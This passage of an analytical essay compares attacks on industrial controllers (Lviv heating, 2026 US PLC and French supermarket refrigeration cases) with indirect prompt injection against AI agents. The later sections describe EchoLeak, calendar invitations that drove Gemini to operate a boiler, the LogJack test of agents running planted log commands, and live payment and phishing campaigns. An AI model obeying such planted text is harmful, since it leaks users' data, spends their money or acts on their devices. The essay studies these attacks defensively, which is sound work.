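Slowik's account of what the attackers wanted is plausible, mainly because it gives them a reason to disable the relays after cutting the power. It is much less certain that the plan would have worked. Even with the relays disabled, the attack would have caused damage only if a surge or fault had occurred when the power returned and the network's other safeguards had failed to stop the current in time. Slowik considered the outcome unclear, given the "myriad of other controls and safeguards" in a transmission network.

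## Lviv 2024: false measurements in a district heating system

On the night of 22 January 2024, heating and hot water failed in Sykhiv, a residential area of the Ukrainian city of Lviv. The municipal heating company, Lvivteploenergo, blamed hackers the next day. Six months later, Dragos, which had also analysed the Kyiv malware, reported that the attackers had made heating controllers give false measurements, and that homes went cold because the controllers acted on them.

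If Dragos's account is right, this is the closest known industrial case to the tank example, in which a controller caused harm by applying its rule to a false reading. But some industrial security specialists doubt important parts of the account, and nearly everything published about how the attack worked is based on one source.

### How a false "hot" reading leaves a building cold

In district heating, a central plant heats water and pumps it through pipes to many buildings. A heating point in or near each building passes some of that heat to the water in the radiators. A controller there measures the temperature of the radiator water and opens or closes a valve to keep the water at a target temperature, which is normally higher in colder weather.

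Suppose the target is 60 °C and the rooms are at 20 °C. The controller opens the valve further if the reading is below 60 and closes it further if the reading is above 60. Now suppose the reading is always *b* degrees higher than the true temperature *T*. The controller stops adjusting the valve when

*T* + *b* = 60, so *T* = 60 − *b*.

If *b* is 30, the radiator water settles at 30 °C while the controller registers 60. A radiator gives off heat roughly in proportion to how much warmer it is than the room. In a 20 °C room, this one is 10 degrees warmer instead of 40, so it supplies about a quarter of the usual heat. If the reading instead sticks at 75, the controller closes the valve completely and never reopens it, while the pump keeps sending cold water round the building.

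A device like the tank's float switch would help less here, because its counterpart in a heating system cuts off the heat when the water gets too hot, and these buildings are in danger from too little heat. The danger also grows with time. T4P's *On the Brink of Utility Disaster* (2026), on a later heating crisis in Kyiv, explains that after 15 to 20 hours without heating, a building's pipes have to be drained to keep them from freezing. In some cases they can't be refilled until the weather stays above freezing.

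### The attack in Dragos's account

*Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024) describes an attack on a heating company that supplied more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv. Its information came from the Cyber Security Situation Center, part of Ukraine's security service. The attackers may have entered the company's network as early as April 2023, through an internet-facing router. They collected passwords in November and December, and connected to IP addresses in Moscow on the day of the attack. The network had too few internal barriers to keep them from reaching the ENCO heating controllers.

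The attackers replaced the controllers' firmware, or built-in software, with an older version that lacked the monitoring the company relied on, so staff could no longer see what the controllers were doing. They also sent commands that made the controllers report inaccurate measurements. The system then operated incorrectly and customers lost their heating. The attackers did not try to destroy the controllers. Repairs took almost two days in sub-zero weather.

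Graham and colleagues don't specify how the measurements were wrong. SecurityWeek's *FrostyGoop ICS Malware Left Ukrainian City’s Residents Without Heating*, also citing Dragos, says the controllers reported cold water as hot, so the system stopped heating it and pumped it to homes cold. In a later diagram of the attack, Dragos (2025) likewise attributes the loss of heat to false temperature readings, which kept the heating equipment from switching on.

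An attack like the one in Lviv could hardly have stayed hidden for months. The older firmware left staff without readings, which is itself a warning sign, and thousands of residents could feel that their radiators were cold. At Natanz, by contrast, staff saw reassuring readings while their machines broke.

Dragos believes the attackers used malicious software that it calls FrostyGoop. The company found copies in a public malware-scanning repository in April 2024. The software communicates using Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that many makes of industrial equipment support, and it can read or change the values stored in a device. Graham and colleagues at first thought, with low confidence, that someone had been using it for tests, but they changed their minds after the Ukrainian attack became known.

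### What the objectors dispute

The objections come from SCADASEC, a discussion forum for industrial security specialists. Trout's *FrostyGoop. A second look at the Lviv heating incident* summarises them without naming the people who raised them, so it is hard to judge how well those people knew the system in Lviv. Trout sells equipment for protecting industrial networks, and Dragos sells software for monitoring them.

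| Point | Graham and colleagues | SCADASEC, according to Trout |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | More than 600 apartment buildings | 324 heating units |
| Duration | Almost two days to repair | Half restored in 6 hours, all in 13 |
| ENCO devices | Controllers whose false measurements stopped the heating | Mainly readers of heat meters, with no clear evidence that they controlled anything |
| Link to FrostyGoop | Attackers used it in Lviv | The only link to ENCO is the address of a device in Romania |

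Both sides agree that part of Lviv lost its heating in January 2024, that FrostyGoop exists, and that it has some connection with ENCO equipment. Trout also cites the mayor, who described the event as a malfunction with a suspicion of outside interference, but the mayor said this on the day itself, while the police were still checking. Ukraine's security service later confirmed to The Record that hackers had compromised Lvivteploenergo's infrastructure (*FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter*).

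### How many buildings, and for how long

Local statements from January 2024 explain much of the disagreement about duration. UNN's *A residential area in Lviv was left without heating* (2024) cites the city council, which said the failure occurred at 02:00 and stopped 324 heating points. Staff had restarted 175 of them (54 per cent) by 09:30. LB.ua's *Lviv neighbourhood left without heating, hot water by hacker attack* (2024) reports the company's estimate that it would finish by 21:00, 19 hours after the failure.

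Kraevskaya, in *Heat supply restored in Lviv's Sykhiv district after suspected hacker attack*, cites the mayor, Andriy Sadovyi, as announcing that Sykhiv had its heating back but only 30 per cent of its hot water. In UNN's *In Lviv, hot water and heating have been restored*, probably from the following morning, the council reported that every house in Sykhiv had heating and 98 per cent had hot water, with the rest due to get it by the end of the day.

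Almost two days is therefore a fair figure for the whole repair, if it includes the last of the hot water. Thirteen hours is plausible for the heating alone, although the company would then have finished well ahead of its own estimate. Graham and colleagues overstate the damage when they call the attack a two-day loss of heating, unless the company and the council were wrong about when the heat returned. Both had some reason to make the recovery look quick, but residents would have noticed if their radiators were still cold.

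The number of buildings affected is less certain. A heating point can serve more than one building, so 324 points might have supplied 600. But Graham and colleagues also write that the company's facility "fed over 600 apartment buildings", which could be the number it normally supplied rather than the number that lost heat. The security service gave The Record a figure of "more than 600 households". That can't be right if it means individual flats, because each stopped heating point would then have served fewer than two. The agency probably meant buildings.

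### Whether the ENCO devices controlled the heat

The false readings could have stopped the heating in the way Dragos describes only if the devices that gave them controlled the heat, or if something else used the readings to control it. Graham and colleagues cite the manufacturer's instructions, according to which ENCO equipment is usually used for "process control" of heating, ventilation and hot water. But Dragos's 2025 diagram shows ENCO equipment connected to heat meters, water meters and the devices that divide a heating bill between flats, which looks more like the metering system that the objectors describe.

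The two descriptions are compatible, since a manufacturer can sell equipment for both jobs and one device can do both. The instructions show what ENCO devices can do, but not how the company had wired them in Lviv. LB.ua quotes the company as saying that the attack had disrupted "the heat supply management system", and the company's staff had to put the heating points back into operation. The attack evidently affected more than billing, but neither fact shows that the ENCO devices were the cause.

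The objectors have a stronger case about the Romanian address, which comes from a settings file for FrostyGoop. A second analysis, *FrostyGoop’s Zoom-In* by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, confirmed that the address belonged to an ENCO device in Romania and that the file contained only instructions to read data. The file was already online in October 2023, three months before the attack. It suggests that whoever wrote it was interested in ENCO devices, but it is not evidence of what happened in Lviv.

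A weaker objection is that, according to Trout, the specialists searched for ENCO devices exposed to the internet in Lviv and found none. In Dragos's account, the attackers reached the controllers through the company's own network, so they didn't need exposed devices.

There is little public evidence that the attackers used FrostyGoop. Dragos analyst Mark Graham told WIRED that the software can work from a distance: "You may potentially never see it in the environment, only its effects." WIRED's article, *How Russia-Linked Malware Cut Heat to 600 Ukrainian Buildings in Deep Winter* (2024), adds that it appears to have run on the hackers' own computer. That would explain why the company's network held no copy, but it also leaves outsiders little to check. *Cold Reality* (O'Meara, Ahlers and Pahl, 2024), a later Dragos presentation, says only that the attackers "likely" used it. The rest of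 Dragos's account could be true even if they didn't, because they could have falsified the measurements with another tool.

### How the case fares under the test

In Dragos's account, the controllers pass the test because their owner wants them to cut the heat when the water is hot enough, and false measurements made cold water appear hot. The case is still mixed, because the attackers also replaced the controllers' firmware. Graham and colleagues say this removed the monitoring, so staff could not see what was happening, while the false measurements stopped the heat. The harmful part of the attack would then be a nearly pure example of using an agent's own rules to cause harm, unlike at Natanz, where the attackers' own commands damaged the centrifuges.

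How to classify the attack depends on what the attackers changed inside the controllers. FrostyGoop can alter the part of a device's memory that holds inputs, outputs and configuration data. The attackers could have left the buildings cold in any of three ways: by changing a stored water temperature, which would falsify an observation; by lowering the target temperature, which would change the policy; or by closing the valve, which would be a direct command.

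Dragos's references to inaccurate measurements and its 2025 description of altered "process variable values" both point to a false observation. Trout, however, interprets the same account as describing an attack that changed valve positions and target temperatures, which would not be an environment attack. Dragos is more credible on this because it had information from the security service, while Trout was working from published reports.

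If the objectors are right and the ENCO devices only read meters, no rule inside them could have cut off the heat. False meter readings might still have caused a central computer or the staff to reduce the supply, which would make the case an environment attack on a different agent. Or the attackers may have switched the heating points off directly, without falsifying any readings.

### One source behind many accounts

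The published accounts of the attack are less independent than they seem. MITRE's *FrostyGoop Incident* (2024) lists nine techniques that the attackers used but cites the same Dragos report for every one. Unit 42 did original work on the software but repeated Dragos's description of the outage and could not confirm that the attackers had entered through the router. Dragos relied on Ukraine's security service for what happened inside the heating company, so the agency's statement to The Record is not independent confirmation. That statement also fits poorly with the longer estimates of the outage, since a spokesperson said that the consequences "were quickly neutralized".

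Details have also changed in later accounts. Axios' *A malware strain is threatening critical services* (2024) reported that officials discovered the software while investigating the attack, and that it was on the heating controllers. But Dragos had found it in a public repository, and Graham and colleagues describe commands that came directly from the attackers' machines. By 2025 Dragos's own account had changed to say that the attackers installed FrostyGoop on a workstation inside the company and cut off "approximately 100,000 customers". According to LB.ua, about 100,000 is the whole population of Sykhiv. Dragos may have learned more in the meantime or simplified the story for a one-page graphic.

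Only the statements from the company and the council don't depend on the security service. They are good evidence of when the heating failed and returned, but they don't mention measurements. The central claim, that controllers withheld heat because they registered cold water as hot, therefore rests on Dragos and its one informant. The claim is plausible because it explains how the heating could fail without damage to the equipment, and Dragos had no obvious reason to invent it. But it is less well supported than the replay code in Stuxnet, which two teams found independently.

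Records that probably exist could settle most of the dispute. The company's repair log would show when each heating point restarted and which buildings it served. Heat meters measure the energy a building receives, so their records would show when the heat stopped, unless the attackers tampered with them. Wiring diagrams would show whether the ENCO devices operated valves, and saved network traffic could show which values the attackers changed.

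Ukraine may have good reasons not to publish such material during a war. Poland has been more open about an attack on 29 December 2025 that shut down a steam turbine at a plant supplying heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska, the national response team, spent more than three months on its analysis and then published it as *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

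## The 2026 attacks on industrial controllers in the United States and France

In 2026, hackers linked to Iran attacked industrial controllers at American water, energy and local government sites. In October, they attacked the refrigeration systems of about 700 French supermarkets. In both countries they mostly changed the controllers' logic or settings, so the machines did harm by following altered rules. In the United States they also altered what operators could see and disabled alarms.

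### The American campaign

The main source on the American attacks is the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory (AA26-097A) from seven government bodies. It came out in April, and the agencies expanded it on 22 July. It describes a group that had been disrupting controllers since at least March. The agencies think the attacks probably escalated because of the fighting between Iran, the United States and Israel, which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security traces to American and Israeli strikes on 28 February.

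The victims had connected their controllers directly to the internet without enough protection. The hackers connected to the controllers using the same software engineers use to program them. They copied the controllers' project files, which hold the logic and settings, then modified or deleted some of the logic and altered data on operator displays.

It is hard to tell how much harm the attacks did. The advisory's summary says that they caused disruption and financial loss, but its main text limits this to "a few cases". The advisory names no victims and gives no costs. The agencies are a good source for what changed inside the controllers, because they worked directly with organisations that the hackers had attacked.

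In an earlier campaign, which began in November 2023, a group called CyberAv3ngers compromised at least 75 controllers in the United States, some of them in water systems. The FBI links the group to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The controllers had built-in displays and were made by the Israeli company Unitronics. The hackers replaced the valid program with their own code, which investigators were still finding in 2026.

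The American agencies do not say that CyberAv3ngers carried out the 2026 attacks. According to the Centre de Coordination des Crises Cyber's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a report from France's cyber defence and intelligence agencies, the unit behind that name claimed responsibility for sabotaging Israeli and American industrial equipment in March and April. The dates fit the attacks, but a group that wants publicity has reason to exaggerate.

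### A controller that kept its normal logic

At one American plant, the hackers installed a project file that kept the logic for the controller's ordinary work but added logic that overrode the instructions for keeping the process within safe limits. The FBI does not identify the plant or the limits.

The same change would be easy to miss in the tank example. Suppose the program keeps its rule to stop the pump at 3 m, but an added line cancels the stop. The tank fills normally until the gauge correctly reads 3 m. Then the pump keeps running, and the tank overflows 20 minutes later. Most of the original policy remains, but the controller fails the test because it measured the level correctly and pumping was wrong at that level.

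Keeping the normal logic probably makes an attack harder to notice than replacing the whole program, as the hackers did in 2023. A plant that stops working attracts attention at once, but one that has lost only its limits can run normally until it needs them, much as a power line can run safely with a disabled relay until a fault occurs. An engineer who glanced at the program might also see the familiar logic and not check further.

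### Silent alarms and altered displays

The hackers' changes also disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic. According to the FBI, this allowed systems to enter unsafe conditions without notifying operators. Without the automatic shutdowns and alarms, staff had to notice the danger themselves, partly from displays that the hackers could alter.

Operators rely on an alarm even when it is silent, because silence usually means that the process is within its limits. Suppose a process is unsafe for 100 hours out of every 10,000, and its alarm sounds in 99 of those hours and never sounds falsely. The alarm is then silent for 9,901 hours, only one of them unsafe. If an attacker disables the alarm, it is silent for all 10,000 hours, including the 100 unsafe ones. The chance that a silent hour is unsafe rises from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and the operator cannot tell from the silence that anything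 has changed.

Like the staff at Natanz, an operator passes the test if they leave a plant running because no alarm has sounded and the screen looks normal. The alarms at Natanz were still working, processing recorded values, whereas the hackers in the American attacks disabled the alarm logic itself.

The evidence that false displays kept operators from acting in 2026 is incomplete. The advisory does not describe what the altered displays showed or report that any operator failed to act because of them. Hackers can also make a display show a frightening value to provoke an unnecessary shutdown. They were more likely trying to hide a problem where they had also disabled the alarms, but the advisory does not say whether both changes happened at the same sites. The agencies say only that the changes made unsafe conditions possible, so it is unclear whether any plant became unsafe.

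The American campaign is at most a mixed case, because the controllers ran altered logic, while the operators may have acted reasonably on false information.

### The French supermarkets

Frost builds up inside commercial refrigerators, so their controllers regularly run a defrost cycle that warms the equipment to melt the frost. On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers used this function against the refrigerated food. The Centre de Coordination des Crises Cyber found that they had changed the defrost settings to high temperatures at about 700 retail sites. Xinhua's *France : plusieurs centaines de supermarchés touchés par une cyberattaque* (2026), citing the French broadcaster BFM TV, adds that they forced the equipment to defrost continuously, with a target of 50 °C.

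The Danish company Danfoss supplied the refrigeration software. It said most of the affected systems were older products that no longer received updates, according to ABC News' *Cyberattack targeting refrigeration systems hits 700 supermarkets* (2026).

The Associated Press' *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing* (2026) reports that temperatures reached 50 °C for about six hours. It also quotes a Paris store director whose freezers reached nearly 40 °C, so 50 °C may have been the target in every store but the actual temperature in only some.

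The French losses are better documented than the American ones. The supermarket chain Intermarché reported losing "tens of millions of euros" in a single day. *Cyberattaques contre des supermarchés*, on the official French information site Vie publique, puts the total food losses at several tens of millions of euros. The Centre de Coordination des Crises Cyber counted at least 15 fires and listed small butchers' shops, an abattoir and food factories among the victims. It also linked the attack to moderate effects on equipment at small hydroelectric plants. France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, said the attack had reached about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets but did not threaten its food supplies.

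The refrigeration controllers fail the test. Defrosting is normally useful, as the isolation valves at Natanz normally protected a cascade, but no true reading would have justified heating frozen food to 50 °C. The attackers had changed the target, which is equivalent to raising the tank's stopping level from 3 m to 5 m.

There is also little sign that the attackers deceived the staff. A 4 a.m. alert to one of the Paris director's suppliers saved most of his fresh fruit and vegetables, though not his frozen food. The grocery chain Coopérative U said the attack affected 80 of its 2,000 stores, most of which prevented disruption to their refrigeration. The attackers may not have needed to hide the temperatures, because few people are in a supermarket in the middle of the night and frozen food can spoil before anyone arrives. The attackers at Natanz, by contrast, wanted to keep damaging machines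 for months.

*Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026) cites earlier research by Team82, a group at the security company Claroty, showing that a compromised Danfoss refrigeration controller could switch off the cooling while still reporting normal temperatures to staff. Nobody has established whether the October attackers used the flaws that Team82 found.

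### Who attacked the supermarkets

Before France named a culprit, François Deruty, a former operations director at France's cybersecurity agency, thought anyone from a state to a disgruntled student might be responsible. He told the Associated Press that people "simply hadn't patched their equipment".

On 9 November, the French authorities attributed the attack to Shahid Kaveh, a unit of the Revolutionary Guard that both France and the United States identify with CyberAv3ngers. Their strongest evidence is that the attackers had used the same infrastructure to search for other industrial equipment, with techniques the unit was known for. They also found traces of Farsi, which someone could have planted. The Centre de Coordination des Crises Cyber adds that a propaganda outlet associated with the unit reported the attack on 13 October, but by then it was already in the news.

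The Paris prosecutor's account differs slightly because her office also found links to a second Revolutionary Guard unit, as Poireault reports in *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack* (2026). Iran's foreign ministry called the accusations malicious and unfounded, according to Xinhua's *L'Iran rejette les accusations françaises d'implication dans une cyberattaque* (2026). The dispute does not affect whether the attack meets the test.

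### Why an intruder in control has little need to deceive a device

Let a controller's policy be π, so that a reading *y* produces the command π(*y*). An attacker who wants a harmful command *u* and can only falsify the reading has to find a value *y*′ for which

π(*y*′) = *u*.

To cause harm with a false reading, an attacker needs some knowledge of the policy, and there may be no reading that works. If a freezer's controller ends every defrost after 20 minutes, whatever temperature it measures, no false temperature will make it defrost for six hours. But an intruder who can change the settings can remove the time limit, and one who can send commands doesn't need the policy.

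An intruder who controls one device may still have to deceive the people and machines outside it, because an operator can stop a process by hand and a separate safety system can shut it down. The industrial cases mostly fit this pattern.

| Attack | What the attackers controlled | What or whom they deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz, pressure attack | The main controller's commands to the valves | The original program, the operators and, in Langner's account, the exhaust-valve controllers |
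| Lviv, in Dragos's account | The heating controllers' firmware | The same heating controllers |
| United States, 2026 | The controllers' logic | Operators, through disabled alarms and perhaps the altered displays |
| France, 2026 | The defrost settings | Nobody, as far as is known |

At Natanz, the original program ran on a device the attackers controlled. But the replay also deceived people, and the exhaust-valve controllers were separate devices.

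Lviv is the exception because, if Dragos is right, the attackers could replace the heating controllers' firmware and perhaps close the valves directly, but they chose to falsify the measurements. That choice could count slightly against Dragos's account, but the measurement might have been the easiest value for them to find or change. A false reading can also be harder to trace than altered logic. The FBI advises plants to compare the program on a controller with a known good copy, which should reveal added logic but would not detect a false measurement if the controller was still following its original rules.

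In August 2026, American agencies issued a second joint warning, the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). It describes hackers searching for poorly protected Siemens controllers in the United States and testing scripts, written with AI, that could read and change a controller's memory, settings and logic. Its main text does not name the hackers. The warning reports no damage, and the agencies think the hackers were probably studying their targets and preparing for later disruption. The agencies add that AI greatly reduces the skill and time needed to write such scripts.

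The hackers disguised the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools to hide them from security teams. This deception was again aimed at people, since the hackers did not need to mislead controllers whose logic they could rewrite.

The Siemens models that the hackers targeted included safety controllers, which may run a plant's safety system. An intruder who has taken over only the main controller must normally deceive the safety system or keep the process within the limits that system enforces. An intruder who can also rewrite the safety controller has less need to do either, and may then have to deceive only the operators.

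## Hidden instructions in the material that AI agents read

In most of the industrial cases, the attackers controlled a device before they deceived anyone. People who attack AI agents may control only a web page or an email that the agent will read. Placing text there to change what the agent does is called indirect prompt injection. If the agent obeys the text as a command, the attack is called an instruction injection.

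Kai Greshake and colleagues first described indirect prompt injection in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023) and showed that it worked on Microsoft's Bing Chat. Researchers have since made several commercial assistants follow strangers' hidden instructions, and criminals have begun to try the same attack. There is much less evidence that anyone has lost money or data this way.

### Why a model can obey text it fetches

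Before a language model processes an agent's context, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the tokens so far are *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the model calculates the probability of each possible next token,

*P*(*x*ₙ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ).

The software picks a token, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation. The model applies the same calculation to the whole context, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and the formula does not distinguish commands from data.

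Developers add markers to show where a user's message or a tool result begins, and they train models to put the user's wishes first. But the markers are also tokens, and the model learned this priority from examples, so it can fail on text that differs from them. The tank's controller separates its rule from its input more firmly, because no level reading, true or false, can rewrite the rule.

Agents sometimes need to follow instructions in tool results, so developers can't solve the problem by training them to ignore all such instructions. Someone who asks an agent to install a program usually wants it to follow the installation guide, and someone who asks it to deal with their email may want it to do what a colleague has requested. The agent has to judge which instructions are part of the task, and one wrong judgment is enough for an attack to succeed.

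### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about an employee's work by searching their emails, documents and chats. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could add instructions to that material by sending the employee an email. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential material, follow the planted instructions and send some of the confidential material to the attacker. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak.

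Copilot could have disclosed much of what the employee was allowed to read. Hive Security lists files from OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams, Microsoft's services for storing and sharing work. It gives the flaw's official severity score as 9.3 out of 10 and calls EchoLeak the first attack of this kind demonstrated on an AI product in use without a click from the victim. Its account opens with a forty-second theft that appears to be hypothetical. Microsoft said that the flaw had affected no customers. It fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

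A similar flaw appeared in another product a few months later. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) reports that if a user asked the email assistant Superhuman AI to summarise recent messages, text planted in one of them would make it send content from dozens of others to an attacker's online form. Those messages included financial, legal and medical information. Willison traces the leak to a rule that let the assistant's output contact certain outside addresses. Superhuman treated the matter as urgent and issued a fix. Blocking such a route stops data from leaving through it, but the assistant may still follow instructions planted in other emails.

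### Calendar invitations that operated a home

Planted text can have physical effects when the assistant that reads it controls household devices. Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair demonstrated this in *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), using Google's assistant Gemini in a flat in Tel Aviv. They put instructions in calendar invitations and then asked Gemini about the coming week's events. Gemini read the invitations, and later in the conversation it turned off the lights, opened the shutters and switched on the boiler.

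The researchers had told Google about the problem months before they published. Google told WIRED that no malicious hackers had used it, and said it had added several protections, including asking users more often to confirm sensitive actions. The demonstration harmed nobody, but it shows that an attacker can operate a heating system without breaking into it if an assistant can read the attacker's messages and has permission to use the boiler.

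### LogJack: planted repairs in a computer's logs

An instruction to operate a boiler is fairly easy to recognise as out of place in a calendar invitation. Written instructions are harder to judge for an agent that repairs software, because following them can be part of its job. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested agents that read cloud computing logs and can run commands to fix faults. Logs record what software has done and which errors have occurred. Software often copies a user's input into the log when that input causes an error, so an outsider may be able to get the agent to read their text without breaking into any system.

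Shah wrote 42 log entries and similar records. Of these, 32 contained planted commands and 10 were harmless controls. Many of the planted commands looked like ordinary repair steps. Obeying them would have widened someone's permissions, sent out data, changed settings or created new resources, and six would have run an attacker's code. The test software intercepted the agents' commands, so none took effect, and it ended each trial at the first dangerous command.

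Shah tried each of the 32 entries five times on eight models, making 160 attacks per model for each set of standing instructions. One set allowed the agent to investigate and fix problems. A second also told it to report its findings and not execute any fixes. The first two columns of figures below show how often each model ran the exact planted command under these two sets. The last two show how often it ran any dangerous command when fixes were allowed.

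| Model | Planted command, fixes allowed | Planted command, told not to fix | Any dangerous command, attack entries | Any dangerous command, harmless entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
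| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Telling the agents not to execute fixes worked very well for seven of the eight models, but Llama still ran the planted command in 30 per cent of attempts. The instruction also stopped every dangerous command on the harmless entries. However, an agent that follows it no longer repairs anything, and because the instruction is only text in the context, nothing forces the model to follow it. Shah also recommends removing tools the agent doesn't need, since an agent that can only read logs cannot run an attacker's code, whatever it has read.

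When a third set of instructions told agents to execute fixes directly, GPT-4o obeyed the six entries that would have run an attacker's code in 28 of 30 attempts, up from 22 when it was only allowed to make fixes. Llama's count fell from 29 to 19. The two Claude models never obeyed these entries under any set of instructions.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command word for word, but it ran dangerous commands of its own in 31 of the 160 attempts, compared with none in 50 attempts on the harmless entries. It recognised an attack in 115 of the 160, so noticing planted text and staying safe are partly separate skills. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed this more clearly in one case, when it judged a planted command suspicious, removed the part that would have sent data to an outside address, and ran the rest, which would have changed a setting in a live system.

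Llama ran dangerous commands in 44 per cent of attempts on harmless entries, so some of its 99.4 per cent result under attack reflects a general tendency to run such commands. Claude Opus 4.6 ran them slightly more often on harmless entries than on attacks, so the planted text seems to have changed which dangerous commands it ran rather than how many. These comparisons are rough because the attack entries may have described faults that called for riskier repairs, and because Shah identified dangerous commands by pattern matching without checking how accurate that method was.

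A low rate may offer little protection against someone who can keep trying. If an agent obeys with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it obeys at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At Opus's rate of 8.8 per cent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 60 per cent. Sonnet's rate was zero, but Shah's 95 per cent confidence interval runs up to 2.3 per cent. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 90 per cent. The true range may be wider, because 160 attempts on 32 entries provide less information than attempts on 160 different entries would.

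Shah also tested filters meant to spot planted text before an agent acts on it. Microsoft's filter and an open-source filter each caught one of the 32 attacks, and Google's caught none. Amazon's did not inspect tool results. The filters detected the same planted text when Shah presented it without the surrounding log, which suggests they had learned what an attack looks like in isolation.

The experiment is useful mainly for showing how widely models differ at the same task, and how much depends on what the agent has permission to do. It doesn't show how often commercial agents would fail, because Shah tested no commercial debugging product and gave the agents tools that accepted any command, whereas a company might allow only a few. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 also date from 2024, and newer models may resist hidden instructions better.

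### Live attempts in 2026

Security companies reported several attempted attacks on AI agents outside the laboratory in 2026. These companies sell protection against such attacks, so they have a reason to exaggerate the danger, but some have acknowledged seeing little harm.

In July, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described a website that posed as documentation for a piece of programming software. Text meant for AI agents presented a payment of $3 by card, or a similarly small sum in cryptocurrency, as a routine step in fixing an error. The site also asked human visitors to pay. Zscaler linked the attacker to ten software repositories that led to similar sites. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* also reports planted text on live websites.

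Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and sent it to the site with each of 26 models. The agent paid when it ran on four of them: two versions of Meta's Llama, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had no spending limit and no real money, though the company calls the result "measurable real-world impact". The test shows that the site could get some agents to pay, but not whether it has done so outside the test.

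The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* notes that none matched the amount the site requested. Zscaler suggests that the larger sums came from earlier attacks. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, states that the attacks caused financial losses. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, and Zscaler's findings don't support that claim. Small losses could have escaped notice, though. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the attacker may have kept the price low to avoid making users suspicious.

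A second website impersonated DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings, and its planted text told models to treat it as the official site. None of the 26 models accepted it when Zscaler also gave them the real DeBank site, which the attacker didn't control. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it read the page alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it had no other source.

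By October, attackers were adding planted text to fraudulent emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda analysed a campaign aimed at both people and their AI assistants. Recipients got an attachment that led to stolen passwords or malicious software. If they overlooked the email, the planted text could make the assistant's summary present it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda also described an invoice whose planted text told the assistant to add a false task to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

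Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists another invoice campaign, which the company reported on 26 October. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, adds that the emails demanded about $88,000, mostly from financial controllers, and contained both an ordinary fraud for human readers and text for AI agents. Sublime Security has nevertheless described attacks on agents that manage mailboxes as "mostly proof of concept", and expects few real ones until such agents become common. The planted text it sees most often targets the AI systems that decide whether an email is malicious.

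None of these accounts identifies a person or company that lost money or data in 2026 because an agent obeyed planted text. Steve Wilson, a security specialist quoted by ReversingLabs, sees signs that attackers are experimenting with the technique, but no evidence that they use it routinely on a large scale in email. Confirmed losses would be hard to find. For example, if an assistant marks a false invoice as urgent and an employee pays it, the company will probably record it as ordinary invoice fraud and may never examine what the assistant read.

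### Whether obedience counts as correct execution

One reason to count instruction injection as an environment attack is that the attacker changes only what the agent reads. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the attacker as someone who can alter outside content such as emails and documents but not the user's request, the standing instructions, the tools or the model. The agent has also learned to follow instructions in its context, so when it obeys a stranger it is doing what its training disposes it to do, much as the tank's controller follows its rule.

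The case against counting hidden instructions as this kind of attack is that a command can't be true or false, so it is hard to say what a true version of the EchoLeak email would be. The problem was that the sender lacked permission, like the customer in Hardy's story, and not that the email gave a false reading, like the tank's.

However, some planted text contains a claim as well as an order. One can then ask whether the agent's action would have been right if the text had been genuine.

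| Case | What the user wanted | What the agent did, or could have done | Right if the text had been genuine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An answer to a question about work | Send confidential material to an outsider | No |
| Calendar invitations | A summary of events | Operate lights, shutters and a boiler | No |
| LogJack, fixes allowed | A fault investigated and fixed | Run a planted repair | Sometimes |
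| LogJack, told not to fix | A report of the findings | Run a planted repair | No |
| Zscaler's payment site | Help with a programming problem | Pay for a worthless licence | Only if the user had allowed purchases |

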